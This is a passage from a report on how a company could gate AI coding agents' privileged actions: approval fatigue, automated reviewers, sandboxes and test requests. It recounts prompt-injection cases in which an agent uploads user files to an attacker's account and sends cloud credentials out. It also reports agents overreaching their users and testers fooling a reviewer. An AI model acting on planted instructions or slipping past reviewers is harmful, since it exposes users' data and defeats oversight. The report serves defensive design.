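Surveys give some idea of how people review requests, though they can't measure error rates. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% of respondents said they take more care over risky requests (those to write, delete or gain privileges).

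Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Engineers who review code carefully may therefore still be poor approvers of agent actions.

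Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully. These are associations in a volunteer sample, but they suggest that the gateway company shouldn't rely on warnings or on its engineers' sense of responsibility.

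The problem is older than AI agents. Salerno and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. Studies of browser warnings and security dialogs found that people paid less attention after repeated exposure (habituation) and that a warning's appearance affected how they responded. An agent's request is harder to judge than most of those warnings because the agent chooses its commands as it works. The user has to decide both whether a command is dangerous and whether it fits the task.

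Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving steps to watching and intervening. This is a reasonable way to supervise changes to code that a developer can restore, but the fleet server could update every gateway before anyone intervened.

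### When a request is worth reviewing

A simple rule compares the harm that a review prevents with what the review costs. The gate should ask a human when:

p × L × d > c + w

Here p is the chance that the request would cause harm if nobody reviewed it, L is the loss in that case, and d is the share of harmful requests the reviewer catches. c is the cost of the reviewer's time, and w is the loss from waiting for an answer. In an emergency, w can be far larger than c because attackers keep taking over unpatched gateways during the wait.

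Suppose a request has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, and a review costs $5. The expected loss is $50. A reviewer with d = 0.6, about the rate in the simulated day, prevents $30 of it. A reviewer with d = 0.1, slightly worse than Anthropic's testers, prevents $5, which covers the cost of the review but not of any delay.

The rule treats each request separately, although each additional prompt can make the engineer less attentive to all the others. Let S be the total of p × L for the requests an engineer already reviews, and suppose one more request lowers d from d₁ to d₂. The new request is worth adding only if:

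p × L × d₂ − S × (d₁ − d₂) > c + w

Suppose the engineer reviews ten requests a day, each with an expected loss of $50, so S is $500. An eleventh request of the same kind lowers d from 0.17 to 0.16. Reviewing it prevents $8 of expected losses, but the engineer pays less attention to the other ten and misses another $5 of losses there. The net benefit is $3, which is less than the $5 cost of the review.

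The effect is worse when the added requests are routine. If the company adds 50 prompts a day with an expected loss of $1 each, and d falls to 0.05 for all 60, the reviews prevent $27.50 of losses a day instead of $85 and cost $250 a day more. The values of 0.17 and 0.05 come from Anthropic's testers, and the decline may be different for firmware engineers.

The rule works badly for rare disasters because nobody knows p. Sending a faulty image to the whole fleet might cost $10 million, at $1,000 for each site visit. If p is 1 in 10,000, even a reviewer with d = 0.1 prevents $100 of expected losses. If p is 1 in 10 million, the same review prevents 10 cents. A company that releases firmware monthly has 120 releases in ten years, too few to tell these two probabilities apart. An attacker who gains control of an agent can also raise p suddenly.

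The expected loss is also misleading if the company couldn't survive the actual loss, and there is no agreed price for an injury caused by a failed pump. For actions that carry either risk, the company should require approval whatever its estimate of p, and put most of its effort into reducing L. Updating ten gateways first instead of 10,000 cuts the possible loss at that step by 99.9%, while a reviewer with d = 0.6 cuts the expected loss by only 60%.

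### Automated reviewers and sandboxes

An automated reviewer is a separate model that approves or refuses an agent's actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a request goes through up to four steps:

1. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review.
2. For most other actions, the reviewer gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt.
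3. If the quick check blocks the action, the reviewer reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.
4. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, return control to a human.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. The agent's arguments and any instructions planted in a file therefore can't reach the reviewer directly.

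Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of them and wrongly blocked 8.5% of routine actions. With the third step, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. Because there were so few cases, the true miss rate with the third step could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

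A reviewer that blocked one routine action in 12 would annoy developers. But the gateway company makes perhaps a few hundred privileged requests a year, so it could use only the strict check and have an engineer look at the few dozen false alarms that result.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network. The other 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals, and only three actions stopped for a human.

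The published catch rates are much higher than those for people:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests in the test | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| People reading Claude Code prompts | 1,053 dangerous commands, one for each tester | 13.6% |
| People reading plain descriptions | Seven overreaching actions for each of 34 participants | 59.6% |
| Anthropic's reviewer | The same 1,053 commands | 89% |
| Anthropic's reviewer, early version | 52 real cases of overreach | 83% |
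| OpenAI's reviewer | Invented cases of overreach | 90.3% |

Only the first and third rows use the same requests, so the other rows can't be used to rank the reviewers. None of the tests involved firmware. An automated reviewer might recognise a command that deletes a database, but without the fleet's records it might miss a firmware image for the wrong hardware revision.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and a model graded the harm.

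Neither company presents its reviewer as fully reliable. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled their company's reviewer into approving commands. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

A sandbox spares people many approval decisions by blocking harmful actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. That figure doesn't measure accidents, but a sandbox limits the damage an agent can do even when nobody is watching. Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and can damage project files if the sandbox lets it write to them.

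Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a sandbox that let an agent contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. A malicious file gave the agent an attacker's access key for Anthropic's service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked the destination address but not whose account would receive the files.

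### Whether human approval can scale

Some in the industry want a verified human decision before an agent takes any consequential action. They include Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, and Yubico, IBM and Auth0, which sell the hardware tokens, agents and identity software in their joint design. Their main argument is that an agent can't produce a token's signature by itself.

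Others consider this unworkable. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), a report from the Black Hat security conference, predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. At the proportions in OpenAI's illustration, 1,000 agents each taking 100 actions a day would produce 7,200 actions that need review. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 60 hours of work a day. With an automated reviewer, only 30 requests would reach a person, taking 15 minutes.

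The joint design requires a tap on a hardware token only for high-risk actions, so nobody has to tap 7,200 times, but the company has to define those actions narrowly. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible, a category that includes sending an email to a customer. Requiring approval for every irreversible call would mean 800 approvals a day for the same 1,000 agents, which is still too many to review well.

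In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel, a senior manager at the networking company Extreme Networks, argues that approval can become a ritual at any scale. Nispel wants agents to work within fixed limits while humans review the outcomes afterwards. In one of Nispel's invented examples, an agent without proper limits repairs a network at 4 a.m. and makes three other changes that the morning reviewer doesn't notice. The example supports limits and good logs, but a morning review could come too late if the agent had installed bad firmware.

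In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that agents need more than a human in the loop. They note that an agent can act on many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread quickly. This is a reason to add limits and ways to undo changes, but not necessarily to remove the human.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest, because the agents they sell are more useful if they stop less often. Anthropic says that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. In its February report, Anthropic argued that rules requiring humans to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The evidence on fatigue supports that argument, but it isn't evidence against requiring human approval for a few important actions.

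Automated review can also fail when the user is deceived. Anthropic describes an internal exercise in which an employee received a friendly email and pasted its instructions into Claude Code. The instructions told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's instructions would find no mismatch, because the user supplied those instructions. A hardware token wouldn't necessarily help either, because the deceived employee might have touched it to approve the transfer. Anthropic's answer is a fixed limit that blocks the transfer whatever the user wants.

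The two sides disagree less about firmware than their headlines suggest. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The gateway company needs only seven approvals for a release, which its engineers can handle. It can leave the thousands of routine actions to sandboxes, fixed rules and an automated reviewer.

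### Fewer, larger and time-limited approvals

Reducing the number of prompts saves time, but it doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a model approved eight harmless actions for one group of participants, so they saw ten prompts instead of 18. Seven of those ten were overreach, but the group blocked just 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the group that reviewed everything. Another group wrote its own rules in advance, saw 10.9 prompts on average and blocked only about 40%.

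A simulated day with 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter. Anthropic's testers got worse over sessions with more than 50 prompts, so cutting hundreds of prompts to a few could still help. But a company that removes prompts should check whether its engineers use the time they save to review the rest.

Grouping related actions into one decision looks more promising. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, but only 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more closely, although many may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous. Timing also matters. *When Should Users Check?* observes that most agents, as of 2025, work through a whole task before the user inspects the result. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in the paper's user study preferred to confirm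 at points along the way.

Actions approved as a group need to be uniform, because one careless approval covers all of them. Updating ten gateways with the same hardware to the same new image makes a sensible group. If the request also changed a firewall setting, the engineer might recognize the update and approve the whole request without noticing the firewall change.

A time-limited grant lets an agent repeat an action without asking until the grant expires. Permanent grants are common but risky. Anthropic reports that about half of active Claude Code command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that most of these rules are broad enough to permit almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them.

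An expiry date would at least remove forgotten grants, though none of these studies tests how much that helps. The company could let the rollout agent restart five named gateways for two hours, with a limit of one restart each.

### A clearer approval page

Many prompts don't give people enough information to decide. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. One prompt showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or production changes without close review. These developers may simply be more careful, but a diff does give them specific changes to check.

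For the pilot of version 4.2.1, the approval page could look like this:

```
INSTALL FIRMWARE ON 10 GATEWAYS IN SERVICE

Version         4.2.0 -> 4.2.1
Image           9f2c41..., matches the signed release
Hardware        10 of 10 gateways match the image
If it fails     Returns to 4.2.0; site visit if that fails too
Check this      GW-0413 went offline twice this week
Agent's reason  Fixes a networking fault

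To approve, enter the number of gateways and touch your token.
[Refuse this request]  [Refuse and stop the task]
```

The page starts with the request's effect instead of the command. It puts the one unusual fact on its own line, so the engineer doesn't have to find it among ten serial numbers. Engineers would soon stop noticing a line that appears on every request, so the gate should show "Check this" only when something is unusual.

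Having to type the number of gateways makes it harder for an engineer to approve an update without reading the request. If the agent had requested 10,000, an engineer who expected a pilot would have to type that number. The company should use this step only for privileged changes, because people who did it 50 times a day would learn to copy the number without thinking.

The two refusal buttons follow a recommendation from Salerno and colleagues to separate refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent may respond to a refusal by trying to reach the same result another way. They also recommend making clear whether an action is reversible.

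### A second reviewer

Adding an automated reviewer to a human one helps much more than adding a human to an automated one. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 stopped by the automated reviewer alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the automated reviewer's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

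Two human approvers can make the same mistakes, just as the release signers can. If each catches 13.6% of harmful requests, together they would catch only 25% even if their mistakes were independent, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking.

The gateway company could send each firmware request to the automated reviewer and the engineers at the same time, and show the engineers the automated reviewer's verdict only after they have decided. If they saw the verdict first, they might rely on it, and the company would be paying for reviews that added nothing. A refusal from the automated reviewer or any engineer would stop the installation.

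### Testing approvers with planted requests

Planted requests let the company measure d for its own engineers. Once a month, the gate could present a request with a deliberate fault, such as an image for the wrong hardware revision or an extra gateway on the list. The faults should resemble mistakes the agents could make, because an absurd request would make the engineers seem better at catching faults than they are.

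An engineer who fails one of these tests has signed a valid approval for a harmful action, so the gate should mark the request's nonce as used on the fleet server before showing the request. That way, the signed record can't install anything. The agents shouldn't be able to see which requests are tests, and neither should the approvers until they have answered.

A few tests are enough to reveal a serious problem. An engineer who catches only 10% of harmful requests has less than a 1% chance of catching at least three out of five. A precise estimate takes more tests. Even if the team catches 12 of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

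The company should also record how often engineers refuse harmless requests, since they could pass every test by refusing anything unfamiliar. Punishing individuals for poor results would encourage this, so the company should use the results to improve the process instead. If the team catches only two of the first ten planted requests, the company should improve the approval page or make the stages smaller before adding a third approver, who would probably miss the same faults.
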